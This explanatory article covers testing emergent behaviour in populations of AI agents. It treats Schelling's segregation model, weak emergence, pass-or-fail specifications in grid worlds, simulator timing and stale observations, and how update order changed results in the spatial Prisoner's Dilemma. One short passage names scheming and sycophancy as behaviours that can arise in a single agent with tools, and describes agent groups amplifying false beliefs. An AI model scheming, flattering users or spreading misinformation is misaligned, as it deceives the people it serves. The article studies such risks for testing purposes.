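# Testing the emergent behaviour of AI agents that act asynchronously on local information

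## What is emergent behaviour, and why does testing agents one at a time miss it?

Emergent behaviour in a system of many AI agents is group behaviour that does not appear when engineers test each agent separately. Two delivery robots may each find their way through a building without fault and still block a doorway when they meet there. Engineers can look for such problems before a system is deployed by letting the agents interact in a simulated environment and observing the results. The methods come partly from the social sciences, where researchers have modelled neighbourhoods and markets this way for more than half a century, and partly from computer science, where the agents now include programs that learn and programs built on large language models.

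### Basic terms

An agent is a program that repeatedly takes in observations and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might turn away after bumping into a wall. A person may have written the policy by hand, or the agent may have learned it in training. A local observation is the part of the environment's state that one agent can perceive when it decides. A driver in fog, for example, has to decide whether to brake while seeing little besides the car ahead. A population is all the agents that share one environment.

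Whether agents update synchronously or asynchronously can also change what a simulation produces. Under synchronous updating, all agents decide from the same snapshot of the world and change together, as players do in rock-paper-scissors. Under asynchronous updating, they observe and act at different times, so some see the effects of others' actions and some do not. Shoppers picking a checkout queue act asynchronously, since each joins after some people have chosen and before others have.

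In an agent-based model, the programmer specifies individual agents and their interactions, runs the simulation, and observes the collective result. For example, a programmer might write rules for single cars and none for traffic jams, and jams form anyway. Axtell and Farmer's survey, *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, lists the usual parts of such a model: agents with their own local data, rules of behaviour, an environment, a scheme for updating the agents, and tools for recording what happens. Typically, no equations tie the state of the whole to the states of the agents. Epstein (1999), in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science*, points out that there is no central controller either; agents typically follow simple rules based on local information.

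### From checkerboards to Sugarscape

In the best-known early model, *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, the economist Schelling (1971) placed 35 stars and 35 zeros in a line in random order to represent people from two groups. Each person wanted at least half of their eight nearest neighbours to be from their own group, and 26 of the 70 were discontented at the start. Schelling moved the discontented people one at a time, from left to right, each to the nearest spot that met this demand. Nobody anticipated anyone else's move. After two rounds everyone was content, and the line consisted of six solid blocks of about twelve people. On average, 81.5% of a person's neighbours were now from their own group. Counting the person as well, that is a majority of more than five to one, although people had asked for only five to four.

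Strict alternation of stars and zeros would also have satisfied everybody. So someone who interviewed these people one by one would have correctly learned that each would accept an evenly mixed neighbourhood, and would have had no reason to expect the blocks.

Small differences in the individual rule can greatly change the group outcome. In a checkerboard version of his model, where each square has up to eight neighbours, Schelling found that when people wanted about one-third of their neighbours to be like them, the ratio of like to unlike neighbours ended up below 1.5 to one. When they wanted one-half, it ended up above four to one. A person with the first preference would look much the same as a person with the second if each were tested alone.

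James Sakoda invented this kind of model before Schelling, who usually gets the credit. *Thomas C. Schelling and James M. Sakoda* (Hegselmann, 2017) traces Sakoda's checkerboard model of social interaction to a 1949 doctoral dissertation and argues that Schelling's model is in a certain sense a special case of it.

Large computer versions followed in the 1990s. The most influential was Sugarscape, which Epstein and Axtell used in *Growing Artificial Societies* to study group formation, trade, combat and the spread of culture. Its agents live on a landscape of sugar and differ in eyesight and metabolism. They move using only local information. Each agent looks as far as it can see, goes to the spot with the most sugar and eats it. In the version documented by JuliaDynamics, a collection of open-source simulation software, 250 agents do this in random order. The updating is therefore asynchronous,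 and an agent late in the order may find that a neighbour has already eaten the sugar. Such rules produced a right-skewed distribution of wealth, with a few rich agents and many poor ones, although no rule specifies how wealth should be distributed.

### Bedau's definition: derivable, but only by simulation

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines a kind of emergence in which a system's rules produce patterns they do not describe. In a system made of small parts, the microstates are the states of the parts, the macrostates are properties of the whole that the microstates constitute, and the microdynamic is the rule by which the microstates change. A macrostate is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the microdynamic and the external conditions (the starting state, plus any outside or chance influences), but only by simulation, which means applying the microdynamic repeatedly and observing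 the result. Bedau proposed this definition as an alternative to an older philosophical view, which he called "uncomfortably like magic", that emergent properties have causal powers of their own over the parts.

Bedau's main illustration is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and a live cell with fewer than two or more than three live neighbours dies. All cells update together, so weak emergence does not depend on asynchrony. One starting pattern, the R pentomino, has five live cells. As far as anyone knew, the only way to find out whether it grows for ever was to run it. It throws off debris for 1,103 steps and then settles into a stable state that fits into a region of 51 by 109 cells.

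Bedau concedes that nobody has proved that no shortcut exists for the R pentomino, and rests the claim on the evidence so far. For the Game of Life as a whole, however, it is proven that no algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. This follows from two facts. Patterns in the game can carry out any computation a computer can, as Conway showed, and no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop (the halting problem).

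Another objection, which *Strengthening Weak Emergence* credits to the philosopher Wilson among others, is that "only by simulation" describes the limits of our knowledge and not a feature of the world. Bedau had anticipated this, and argued that even a calculator of unlimited power would have to go through the steps, though much faster than we do. The dispute makes little difference for testing, since the tester has to run the system either way.

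Axtell and Farmer compare a single run to a small theorem: if agents start in these states and behave in these ways, then after so many interactions they end up in those states. The theorem is certain but very narrow, so broader claims need many runs. Bedau illustrates this with the glider, a five-cell pattern that moves diagonally across the grid. There is usually no way to tell in advance whether a given random start will soon produce a glider, but anyone can run many random starts and count how often one appears. Much of the testing of agent populations also measures frequencies over many runs.

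### A pass-or-fail test

Bedau's definition explains why one has to run the whole system. It has nothing in it about good and bad outcomes, and those are what a tester cares about. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, supply a definition with that element. They begin with a specification F, a statement of acceptable behaviour that a system either meets (true) or violates (false). Write π₁ to πN for the policies of N agents and π for the joint policy, meaning all of them acting together. The population has an emergent property with respect to F when

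F(π) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ F(π₂) ∧ … ∧ F(πN)

where ∧ means "and". The right-hand side is the verdict of somebody who tests each agent separately and approves the system if every one passes. The left-hand side is the verdict on the system itself. Emergence is a disagreement between the two.

The researchers built two small grid worlds in which this happens. Two agents move up, down, left or right, losing 1 point for every step and gaining 50 for every target. The researchers tried two kinds of agent, a planner and a learner. The planner knows the map, computes a short route round the targets and ignores the other agent. The learner was trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error on rewards. Its local observation is four numbers, its own coordinates and those of the nearest target. Nothing in it reveals that another agent exists. The researchers trained the learners independently and only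 then put them together, much as a factory might combine machines from different vendors.

In the first world, a wall with one doorway separates two rooms. Each agent starts in one room and has its target in the other.

1. Alone, each agent takes the shortest path through the doorway and reaches its target. If F requires every agent present to arrive within 30 steps, both pass.
2. Together, they set out at the same moment. They started equally far from the doorway, so they get there simultaneously.
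3. Neither can pass and neither policy contains anything about giving way. They stand there until the run ends at step 30, with no target reached.

The separate tests give true and true. The joint test gives false.

The second world has coins on a quarter circle and no obstacle between them. The agent on the left starts equally far from the top-left and bottom-right coins, so its choice between them is effectively random. The other agent starts closer to the bottom-right coin.

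1. Suppose the left agent picks the bottom-right coin. It needs four steps more than its rival and arrives to find the coin gone.
2. It turns to the next nearest coin, which is also the next nearest for the rival, and the rival is ahead.
3. This repeats until no coins are left. In the five-coin layout the rival collects everything in 20 steps while the left agent trails behind and collects nothing.

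In both failures, the designers put a tie into the starting positions, but the coin failure is not a fluke of that setup. When Altmann and colleagues generated 20 random layouts with between 2 and 12 coins, both kinds of agent showed the unwanted behaviour in 15 of them.

### What the repairs changed

Altmann and colleagues adjusted the rewards or the observations. They did not use the obvious fix, telling each agent about the other, because they assumed that full global information may not be available.

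| World | Agent | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Planner | A step costs 0.55 plus 0.05 times the agent's vertical coordinate, which breaks the tie in favour of the upper coin | The agents share the work; on average at least four steps fewer over the random layouts |
| Coins | Learner | If the other agent stands on the path to a coin, that coin counts as farther away | The same division of work, also at least four steps fewer on average |
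| Doorway | Planner | Step costs vary over the grid, so that one route to the doorway becomes longer | Both targets reached, in 16.8 steps on average |
| Doorway | Learner | If both agents are equally far from their targets, one gets an extra target to visit first | Both targets reached, in 13 steps on average |

In the five-coin layout, the left agent now takes the two upper coins and the other agent takes the remaining three. The learners' results come from the training runs that worked, which were nine out of ten for the coins and only six out of ten for the doorway. The researchers also note that the coin repair can fail when two paths to the same coin cross only just before it.

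I would not read too much into these repairs, because the researchers knew what the fault was before they designed them. The learners' repairs also restore some of the missing information, since lengthening a path or noticing a tie requires knowing where the other agent is. The planners' repairs do not need this information at run time, but the designer used it to choose the costs. The experiment does establish that the fault lay in the costs or observations the agents were given, because changing these removed it while the planning and learning methods stayed the same.

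### Could separate tests have predicted it?

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that individually safe agents may not form a safe system, and that failures often take time to develop. The agents therefore need to be tested together, set up as they will be in use, over many rounds. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) goes further, stating that collusion, cascading failures and information leaks between agents "cannot be predicted from single-agent safety evaluations".

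That would be too strong for the doorway. A recording of each solo run shows when the agent enters the doorway, so comparing the two recordings shows that both agents are there at the same step. The pass-or-fail verdict leaves this information out. But the comparison works only until the agents first interact. In the coin world, once the rival has taken the first coin, the left agent's solo recording no longer applies, because the agent now faces choices that never came up when it was alone. With more agents and longer runs, nearly everything happens after the first interaction. The rule holds in those cases for the reason Bedau gave, which is that somebody has to work through the steps.

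### What the definition lets in

Whether behaviour counts as emergent under the formula depends heavily on the choice of F, as the coin world shows. If F requires only that all coins get collected, each agent succeeds alone and the chasing pair succeeds too, so there is no emergence, even though one agent in the pair did nothing useful. If F requires every agent present to collect a coin, the chase counts as emergent. If F sets a time limit so tight that only two agents sharing the work can meet it, each agent fails alone and the chasing pair also fails. The two sides of the formula then agree, so the chase does not count as emergent. The repaired pair meets the limit, so the two sides disagree and the repaired behaviour counts as emergent instead.

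That last case fits the definition because the inequality can hold in either direction. Two people carrying a table that neither could lift alone show emergent behaviour in this sense, as do two people stuck in a doorway. Later in the same paper, Altmann and colleagues use the word more narrowly. A designer has to split an intended global behaviour into separate specifications for the individual agents, and something is lost in the process. Emergence is then the case where all the local specifications hold but the global one fails. This definition excludes welcome surprises and is closer to what a safety tester is looking for. It also assumes that the designer can state the global behaviour accurately, which the researchers admit may not be true in practice.

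Another objection is that the doorway example barely counts as emergence. Two programs, each written as if the other did not exist, get in each other's way. Anyone who knows the two path lengths can predict this on paper, so it is not weakly emergent by Bedau's standard. Altmann and colleagues say they are concerned with a type of emergence that is unpredictable and involves many kinds of feedback, and a collision of two shortest paths hardly fits that description. The objection is fair philosophically, but the broad sense of emergence is more useful for testing, because interference that nobody modelled can stop a warehouse just as well as something subtler, and separate tests that record only pass or fail will miss both. A true-or-false test doesn't show how large the effect is, which is one reason other researchers have proposed numerical measures.

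### Emergence inside a single model

People who work on large language models also use "emergent" for abilities that larger versions of a model have and smaller versions lack. This sense doesn't require a population of agents. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) distinguishes another sense that is easy to confuse with the collective one, in which new behaviour arises between a single agent and its surroundings, such as its tools and memory. It gives scheming and sycophancy as examples. A thorough test of one agent with its tools attached could in principle find them.

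Collective emergence may not appear in any test of a single agent. *Agentic Microphysics* gives a hypothetical example in which no agent would spread misinformation on its own, but the group may still amplify a false belief as agents pass it to one another. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a similar result from experiments with naming games, in which agents have to settle on a shared name for something. Strong collective biases arose in populations whose members had shown no bias individually.

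## How does a simulator give agents local and out-of-date information?

A simulator stores the true state, a complete description of the environment at one moment, and passes parts of it to the agents. In Altmann and colleagues' coin world, the true state included both agents and every coin, but each agent received only four numbers. What an agent can act on depends on how much of the true state the programmer passes to it and how old that information is by the time it acts.

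### The parts of a simulator

The observation function computes each agent's local observation from the true state. This observation can also include some global information. *ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a shooting game in which four agents collect coins or fight each other. A multimodal model (a language model that also takes images) controls each agent. It receives the view from the agent's position, the agent's health and ammunition, and the coordinates of every coin and gun turret in the arena. It does not receive the other players' positions, so it has to spot those players in the image.

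Information can also leak to agents through the actions the simulator offers them. *Jevolution* (Huang, Hooda and Gupta, 2026) simulates rabbits and wolves that choose from a list of legal moves prepared by the simulator. To work out a route, the simulator may use parts of the map that the animal cannot see. The researchers note that an animal may therefore find its way better than its own observation would allow.

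Messages between agents need their own rules for range and delay. In the same simulation, a rabbit's signal arrives 0.2 simulated seconds after the rabbit sends it and expires six seconds after sending. The wolf may have moved on before the signal expires, so a warning can easily outlast the danger.

The activation schedule determines when each agent acts. The rabbits' and wolves' decisions come from a model on a remote server, and each group can have at most six requests open at once, so an animal that is ready to act may have to wait before the simulator sends its request.

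The log has to record time spent waiting in the queue separately from the age of the information an animal acts on. Huang and colleagues define two delays. Queue delay runs from the moment an animal may act to the moment the simulator captures its observation and sends the request. Observation age runs from then until the simulator applies the decision. Suppose an animal waits ten seconds in the queue and the simulator applies its decision one second later. The animal acts on information that is one second old, but if the log recorded only the total delay, the information would appear to be eleven seconds old.

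Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues (2026), in *Testing BDI-based multi-agent systems using discrete event simulation*, add that agents must get the time and their random numbers from the simulator. If an agent reads the computer's clock instead, two runs with the same random seed can differ, and a tester may not be able to reproduce a failure to find its cause.

### Three ways to handle time

The simplest method is to use fixed rounds, in which the simulator moves time forward by a constant amount, lets every agent choose an action, and updates the world. *GenWorld* (2026), a city simulator for language-model agents, typically uses rounds of 15 minutes. Within a round, the agents may update synchronously or take turns, each with a fresh observation. In both cases, the simulator discards the timing of events within the round.

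A discrete-event simulation keeps a queue of future events instead, each with a timestamp, and repeats four steps:

1. Take the earliest event from the queue.
2. Move the clock to that event's time.
3. Carry out the event and update the true state.
4. Add any new events that follow from it, such as the end of an action that has just begun.

Nothing changes between events, so the clock can jump from one to the next whether the gap is a millisecond or a day. Actions can therefore have durations, and in *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025), the scheduler places each action at the current time plus the action's duration. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) applies the same loop to bargaining. The simulator turns each offer into a sentence, sends it to the other party, and adds the reply to the queue.

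When two events have the same timestamp, the simulator needs a rule for which goes first. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) sorts events by time, then by priority, then by sequence number. *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026), which simulates language-model servers and has no agents, uses the same three keys and settles any remaining ties in favour of the lowest-numbered server. Favouring the lowest number keeps runs repeatable, but if agents competed under this rule, the lowest-numbered agent would win every tie, so the rule is part of the activation schedule.

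In the third method, the world advances every fraction of a second of real time without waiting for the agents, so an agent misses whatever happens while it is choosing its next action. This suits language-model agents because their response time varies and the programmer does not have to guess it in advance. The drawback is that no two runs have exactly the same timing.

### Three agents and one free slot

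Suppose that robots A, B and C share a charging station with one free slot. At time 0 the simulator shows all three that the slot is free. Each decides to claim it, and they act after 2, 5 and 11 seconds. A discrete-event simulation handles this as follows:

1. At time 0, each robot receives the observation "slot free". The queue now holds three claims, at 2, 5 and 11 seconds.
2. The clock jumps to 2. A claims the slot, and the true state changes to "occupied".
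3. The clock jumps to 5. B claims the slot. Its observation is five seconds old and has been wrong for three.
4. The clock jumps to 11. C claims the slot, on an observation that has been wrong for nine seconds.

All three have claimed the same slot. Depending on how the programmer wrote the environment, it might reject the claims from B and C, or it might let each new claim overwrite the last, so that A loses a slot it was already using.

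If the same robots instead take strict turns, each with a fresh observation on its turn, A claims the slot, and B and C each find it occupied and go elsewhere. A tester would see no conflict and conclude that the robots share the station without trouble, although their policies have not changed.

| How the simulator handles time | Claims on the slot | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict turns, fresh observation each turn | 1 | Whoever has the first turn |
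| Fixed round, one snapshot for all | 3, all in the same round | Whoever the tie rule favours |
| Event queue, observation at time 0 | 3, at 2, 5 and 11 seconds | A |
| World on its own clock | 3, at roughly those times | Probably A, but timings vary between runs |

The synchronous round reveals the conflict, but it cannot show that C acted much later than A. That delay matters if the tester wants to know whether quickly checking again before claiming would have helped.

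An event queue does not guarantee stale information either. If the simulator takes each observation at the moment of the action, B and C will find the slot occupied and there will be no conflict, even with the same queue and delays. Huang and colleagues therefore ask that any experiment on delay specify whether the observation comes before or after the delay.

Observations can also be out of date when an agent receives them. In *Simulate Before You Scale*, the part that distributes requests gets the servers' state only from snapshots, and each snapshot refresh is an event in the queue. If the charging station had a notice board that the simulator refreshed every ten seconds, a fourth robot that looked at second 7 would still read "free", five seconds after A had plugged in.

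### A world that does not wait

Wang and colleagues built their game on the third method. Standard interfaces for training and testing agents run everything in one thread (one sequence of instructions), so the world stops until the slowest agent has answered. The Multi-Agent Asynchronous Gym instead runs the environment and each agent in separate threads. These threads communicate only through buffers, small stores that hold one item each. Every agent has one buffer for observations and one for actions.

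The environment's thread works like this:

1. It writes each agent's first observation into that agent's observation buffer, with version number 0, and marks all action buffers as empty.
2. At each tick it checks every action buffer. If there is an action, it takes it and empties the buffer. If there is none, it uses a default action, which in the experiments is to do nothing.
3. It applies all the actions together, computes the new state, raises the version number by one, and overwrites every observation buffer.
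4. It sleeps until the tick is over, then returns to step 2.

Meanwhile each agent's thread runs a loop of its own:

1. It reads the latest observation and its version number.
2. If it has already used that version, it sleeps briefly and checks again.
3. Otherwise it notes the version number, lets the model think, writes the resulting action into the action buffer, and starts over.

The observation buffer holds only the newest observation, so a slow agent skips versions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a median response time of 3.2 seconds, which is about 13 ticks of 250 milliseconds or about 81 ticks of 40 milliseconds. The version number stops an agent from processing the same observation twice, but an old decision can still take effect because the environment never checks which version an action was based on. To measure staleness, a tester would have to store the version number with the action.

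Gemini scored much lower on the cooperative level when the world did not wait for it. It scored 0.78 out of 1 when the world waited, 0.13 with 250-millisecond ticks and 0.04 with 40-millisecond ticks. A simple rule-based bot that answers almost instantly scored 0.33 or 0.34 in all three conditions, so the asynchronous interface did not itself make the game harder.

It is less clear how much of Gemini's loss comes from stale information. A slow agent also acts less often, because it stands still on every tick for which it has no action ready. Wang and colleagues added artificial delays to a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 27B, with 250-millisecond ticks. Adding three seconds lowered its average score from 0.33 to 0.12, but it also lowered the share of ticks with a new action from 0.74 to 0.08. This shows that delay lowers the score, but separating the effect of old information from that of idleness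 would require comparing agents that act equally often on observations of different ages.

A real-time run is also difficult to repeat exactly, because the answer times of commercial models depend on network conditions and server load. A tester could record the answer times from one run and use them as durations in an event queue, which would then reproduce the same timing in every run.

### Agents that sense, deliberate and act

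In the charging example, the conflict arises because A acts after B looks but before B acts. A simulator can reproduce this conflict only if it allows events to happen between those two moments. Baiardi and colleagues studied this problem in belief-desire-intention agents, an established design for agents that people program by hand. Such an agent stores beliefs about the world, desires (its goals), and intentions (the plans it has committed to). It repeats three phases: it senses, updating its beliefs from observations and messages; it deliberates, picking something to respond to and a plan for doing so; and it carries out one action.

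To run these agents on an event queue, the programmer has to decide how much of the loop counts as one event. The researchers distinguish four options, from coarse to fine:

- One event runs the full loop of every agent in the population.
- One event runs the full loop of a single agent.
- One event runs a single phase of a single agent.
- One event is a single internal step, such as adding one belief.

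With either of the first two options, an agent senses and acts within the same event, so no other agent can take the slot in between. The agents are still taking turns with fresh observations, even though the simulator has an event queue. Splitting the loop into phases lets other agents act between an agent's sensing and its action. Splitting it further makes no difference to an observer outside the agent, and the researchers did not implement that option.

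They tested the other three mappings on a simulated flock of drones, in which 16 followers had to stay evenly spaced around a leader flying in a circle. The program was deliberately simple and relied on the drones being closely in step. They ran each setting 100 times. When all the drones ran their program loop steadily once per second, both coarse mappings showed the formation holding. The phase-by-phase mapping showed much larger errors, and the drones held formation only if they ran the loop twice per second. A developer who had used either coarse mapping would have approved a program that needed faster hardware or a better design.

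The researchers then ran the same agent code outside the simulator, with each drone's program as a separate thread on a desktop computer. The formation error did not settle, which agrees with the phase-by-phase result. However, the agreement is rough. The threads looped as fast as the processor allowed, and the drones' positions were still only numbers in a program.

A finer mapping also does not produce realistic timing by itself. In the phase-by-phase runs, the researchers gave deliberation and action random delays, each averaging one second when the drones looped once per second. Only the fine mapping can represent such delays, but somebody still has to find out how long the real agents take.

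### Letting distant agents run ahead

Finer timing adds events and slows the simulation, and language-model agents are already slow. *AI Metropolis* (Xie, Kang and colleagues, 2024) examined a well-known simulated town in which 25 language-model agents go about their day in rounds of ten simulated seconds. The simulation spent about 95% of its running time waiting for the model. No agent could start a round until every agent had finished the previous one, so a single long conversation held up the whole town. Yet on average an agent's next step depended on only 1.85 agents, counting itself.

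Their simulator lets an agent start its next round early if nobody who is behind could still affect what it sees. Let r be the distance an agent can see, and v the greatest distance that an agent or a piece of information can travel in one round. If A is s rounds ahead of B, A may go on only if

distance between A and B > r + (s + 1) × v

The term s × v allows for what B might still do in the rounds A has already finished, and the remaining v allows for A's next move towards B. If the condition fails, A waits. B never has to wait for A, because B is behind. When two agents are in the same round and no more than r + v apart, they form a cluster and go through the round together. The developer's rules settle any conflict between them, such as when both want the same bathroom.

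Agents in the town see four cells in each direction. If they move at most one cell per round, two agents in the same round have to proceed together when they are within five cells of each other. If two agents stay 20 cells apart, one can get 15 rounds ahead, or two and a half minutes of simulated time, before it has to wait for the other.

The rule is cautious, since it makes A wait for anything B could do, even if B never does it. Simulations still ran 1.3 to 4.15 times as fast as in a version that also called the model for many agents at once but kept them all in the same round. Xie and colleagues measured this by replaying recorded model calls and movements, which fix what every agent does, so the measurements cover only speed. The derivation shows that the shortcut leaves influence between agents unchanged, provided that r and v are correct. In a world with telephones or social media,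 information crosses the map in a single round, so v would be so large that hardly anyone could run ahead unless the programmer replaced distance on the map with a measure of who can contact whom.

The computer processes the town's agents out of order, but inside the simulated world they all still move in common rounds. The town is therefore not asynchronous in the sense that matters for the charging slot.

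### How common is asynchrony?

In most systems of language-model agents, the charging-slot conflict could not arise as it did in the event queue. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2025) states that asynchrony "is typically absent" from these systems. The agents usually work one after another, as in a production line, or in parallel on separate pieces of work.

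That paper contains two separate surveys. In the first, the researchers classified the environments in about 110 benchmark and evaluation papers from 2023 to 2025. Most were partially observable, meaning that agents saw only part of the state, so local information was already common. Most were also deterministic and text-based, and moved in discrete steps. The claim about asynchrony rests on the second survey, which found 22 works that explicitly model or discuss asynchronous interaction. The researchers mention a list of more than 1,400 papers on language-model agents for scale, but they do not report checking all of them, so 22 in 1,400 is not a measured rate.

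The figure of 22 may be too high, because the search counted works that discuss asynchrony along with works that implement it. One of the 22 is the simulated town that Xie and colleagues sped up, and their analysis shows that it ran in rounds shared by all agents.

The tools have improved since then. *Gaia2* (2026) uses an environment with a time-ordered event queue, so a friend's message might arrive one minute into the run whatever the agent is doing. The environment can also host several agents at once. Huang and colleagues' world of rabbits and wolves keeps changing while the model decides. But when Wang and colleagues compared their game with eight other multi-agent benchmarks for multimodal models, seven paused while the models were thinking, and the eighth ran only partly in real time. On this evidence, La Malfa and colleagues' claim still describes common practice in 2026, even though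 environments that keep running while the models think are now available.

A newer framework, AsyncLLM, addresses a different kind of asynchrony by splitting a single agent into several processes that run at the same time (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026, *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*). One may watch a video stream while another reasons about events so far and a third writes the answer. They share the model's internal memory, so each can read the others' unfinished work without waiting for a message. This requires no extra training. In a test with 34 tasks that involved watching a computer's logs for faults, the asynchronous agent got 19 right, against 21 for an ordinary agent that read everything before answering. The asynchronous agent answered after seeing 55% of the log on average.

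An agent of this kind could notice that the charging slot was gone while it was still planning to claim it, so its information would be less out of date when it acted. But the processes inside it share memory, whereas separate agents each have only their own observations. Yakushev and colleagues tested single agents on video, games and logs, but did not test several agents in one environment.

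## Does the order and timing of actions change what a population does?

Suppose two agents both start on the first of two servers. At every tick, or step of simulated time, each agent compares the loads and moves if fewer agents are using the other server. If they act simultaneously, both see that the second server is empty and move there. On the next tick, both see that the first server is empty and move back, and they keep moving back and forth forever. If they follow the same policy but take turns, one agent moves, the other then finds one agent on each server, and neither moves after that.

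Most real systems lie somewhere between these extremes. Let each agent act in a given tick with probability p, independently of the other. They settle as soon as exactly one of them moves, which happens in a given tick with probability 2p(1 − p), so on average they need

1 / (2p(1 − p)) ticks.

At p = 0.5 this is 2 ticks. At p = 0.9 it is about 5.6, because they usually move together. At p = 1 they never settle.

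Stale information brings the swapping back even if the agents never act at the same moment. Suppose they take strict turns again, but read the loads from a notice board that the simulator refreshes only after both have had a turn. The first agent reads that the second server is empty and moves there. The second agent reads the same outdated notice and follows. The board then shows that the first server is empty, and both move back.

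Random timing gives only partial protection. Suppose each agent knows which server it is on but sees the loads as they were one tick earlier. After one agent has moved, the other still reads that the old server is crowded, and with probability p it follows. The average time until they settle for good becomes

(1 + 5p² − 4p³) / (2p(1 − p)²) ticks.

| Chance that an agent acts in a tick | Ticks to settle, fresh readings | Ticks to settle, readings one tick old |
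|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 5.6 | 119 |
| 1 | never | never |

A delay in the reading barely affects agents that act rarely, because the reading is usually up to date by the time the second agent acts. For agents that act nearly every tick, a one-tick delay makes the wait about twenty times as long.

### The dispute over cooperation on a grid

The best-known argument about timing concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player scores more by defecting, but two defectors do worse than two cooperators. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May put the game on a grid, where each player plays against its eight neighbours and itself. Against a cooperator, a cooperator scores 1 and a defector scores b, the temptation payoff. Either scores nothing against a defector. Each player adds up its payoffs, then copies whoever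 scored highest among those nine. All players copy at once. Nowak and May found that cooperators and defectors could persist together indefinitely in moving patterns, and that for some values of b the share of cooperators came out the same whatever the starting arrangement.

Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, objected that animals and people have no common clock that makes them all change at once. They repeated Nowak and May's experiment on a 99 by 99 grid with a single defector in the middle. When all players updated at once, the grid produced the same symmetrical pattern that Nowak and May had found, which the paper shows at 217 generations. When at most one player updated at a time, with the same average number of updates per generation, everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations. The same thing happened from every starting grid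 that contained at least one defector.

A calculation for a straight boundary with only cooperators on one side and only defectors on the other, with b = 1.85, helps to explain the difference.

1. A cooperator at the boundary earns 1 from each of five neighbours and 1 from itself, so it scores 6. A defector at the boundary has three cooperating neighbours and scores 3 × 1.85 = 5.55.
2. Every defector at the boundary therefore wants to copy a cooperator. If they all update together, the whole row converts, the boundary stays straight, and cooperation gains a row.
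3. If only one of them updates, it becomes a lone cooperator sticking out of the line. The defectors on either side of it now have four cooperating neighbours each and score 7.4, while the best cooperators next to them score 7.
4. Those two defectors stay as they are. If nothing else has changed when the lone cooperator's next turn comes, it copies one of them, and the boundary is back where it began.

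In *Network Regularity and the Influence of Asynchronism on the Evolution of Cooperation*, Grilo and Correia saw a similar process in full simulations, although their players did not play against themselves. Under synchronous updating, clusters of cooperators grew quickly through their straight edges and often merged. When players updated one at a time, the edges became ragged, the clusters grew more slowly, and defectors remained between them.

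Huberman and Glance also tried asynchronous players that acted on old scores, and more cooperation survived when the delay was longer. This fits the arithmetic, because a defector next to the lone cooperator would still be using the scores from before the conversion, 5.55 against 6, so it would convert as well. On the grid, as with the servers, agents that act at different times on the same old information behave partly as if they had acted together. But Huberman and Glance point out that delayed updating does not reduce to the synchronous case, and the population took longer to settle when delays lasted several generations. They give no figures for these runs, so the size of the effect is unknown.

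### How fragile was the original result?

Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024) reproduced the collapse in *Robustness and fragility*, a chapter of an online textbook, using an 81 by 81 grid with b = 1.85. About 32% of the players cooperated in the long run under synchronous updating, and none did when players updated one after another in random order. The chapter also cites a 1996 finding by Mukherji and colleagues that cooperation disappears once about 15% of the players update out of step with the rest.

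But timing was only one of several assumptions holding the result up. Izquierdo and colleagues made three other changes, one at a time, and each was about as damaging:

- When players no longer played against themselves, cooperation did not emerge.
- Paying two defectors 0.1 each instead of nothing, which makes the game a true Prisoner's Dilemma, had the same effect.
- When players picked a strategy at random 5% of the time, about 3% cooperated, and nearly all of those were random picks.

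They then lowered the temptation payoff to 1.3 and made all four changes at once. The share of players who cooperated rose from a quarter at the start to more than half in the long run. This is consistent with the boundary arithmetic. With b = 1.3 and the original rules, the defectors beside a lone cooperator score 5.2, against 7 for the best-scoring cooperator next to them, so they also switch to cooperating and the boundary keeps advancing. Without self-play and with 0.1 for mutual defection, the scores are closer, 5.6 against 6, but the boundary still advances.

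So Huberman and Glance were right about the case they tested, but that case was unusually delicate. Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May (1994) replied in *Spatial games and the maintenance of cooperation* with simulations under many more conditions, some of them asynchronous, in which cooperation survived. Their evidence was mostly pictures of the grid. As Grilo and Correia (2008) point out in *The Influence of Asynchronous Dynamics in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, it is hard to tell from snapshots how much the switch to asynchronous updating changed.

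Grilo and Correia measured the effect of update timing. They gave 2,500 players a probability of updating in each time step, from 0.1 to 1 (full synchrony), and ran every combination of settings 30 times. They also varied how strongly players favoured successful neighbours when copying. A player copies a neighbour with a probability proportional to that neighbour's average payoff raised to the power d. At d = 1, a neighbour with twice the payoff is twice as likely to be copied. When d is large, players nearly always copy the neighbour with the highest payoff. Nowak and May's rule is the extreme case, in which players copy only the best.

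In the large majority of settings, cooperation increased as the players became less synchronous. The exceptions had high values of d. Small changes in the update probability usually made little difference, but some had abrupt effects. Often nobody cooperated at full synchrony, but cooperation appeared as soon as the update probability fell slightly below 1. A tester who ran only the synchronous version of such a model would have missed this cooperation. Grilo and Correia also tried fixed periodic schedules instead of random ones, and the results were much closer to those of random asynchronous updating than to those of synchronous updating.

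In a study of network regularity with 10,000 players, the effect of timing depended on who was connected to whom. The percentages below are averages over a range of Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, for players who always copy their highest-scoring neighbour.

| Connections between players | Cooperators, synchronous | Cooperators, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Regular grid, eight neighbours each | 17.9% | 16.4% |
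| Same grid with 5% of links rewired at random | 18.2% | 18.4% |
| Network with a few highly connected players, payoffs added up | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| The same kind of network, payoffs averaged | 6.6% | 8.6% |

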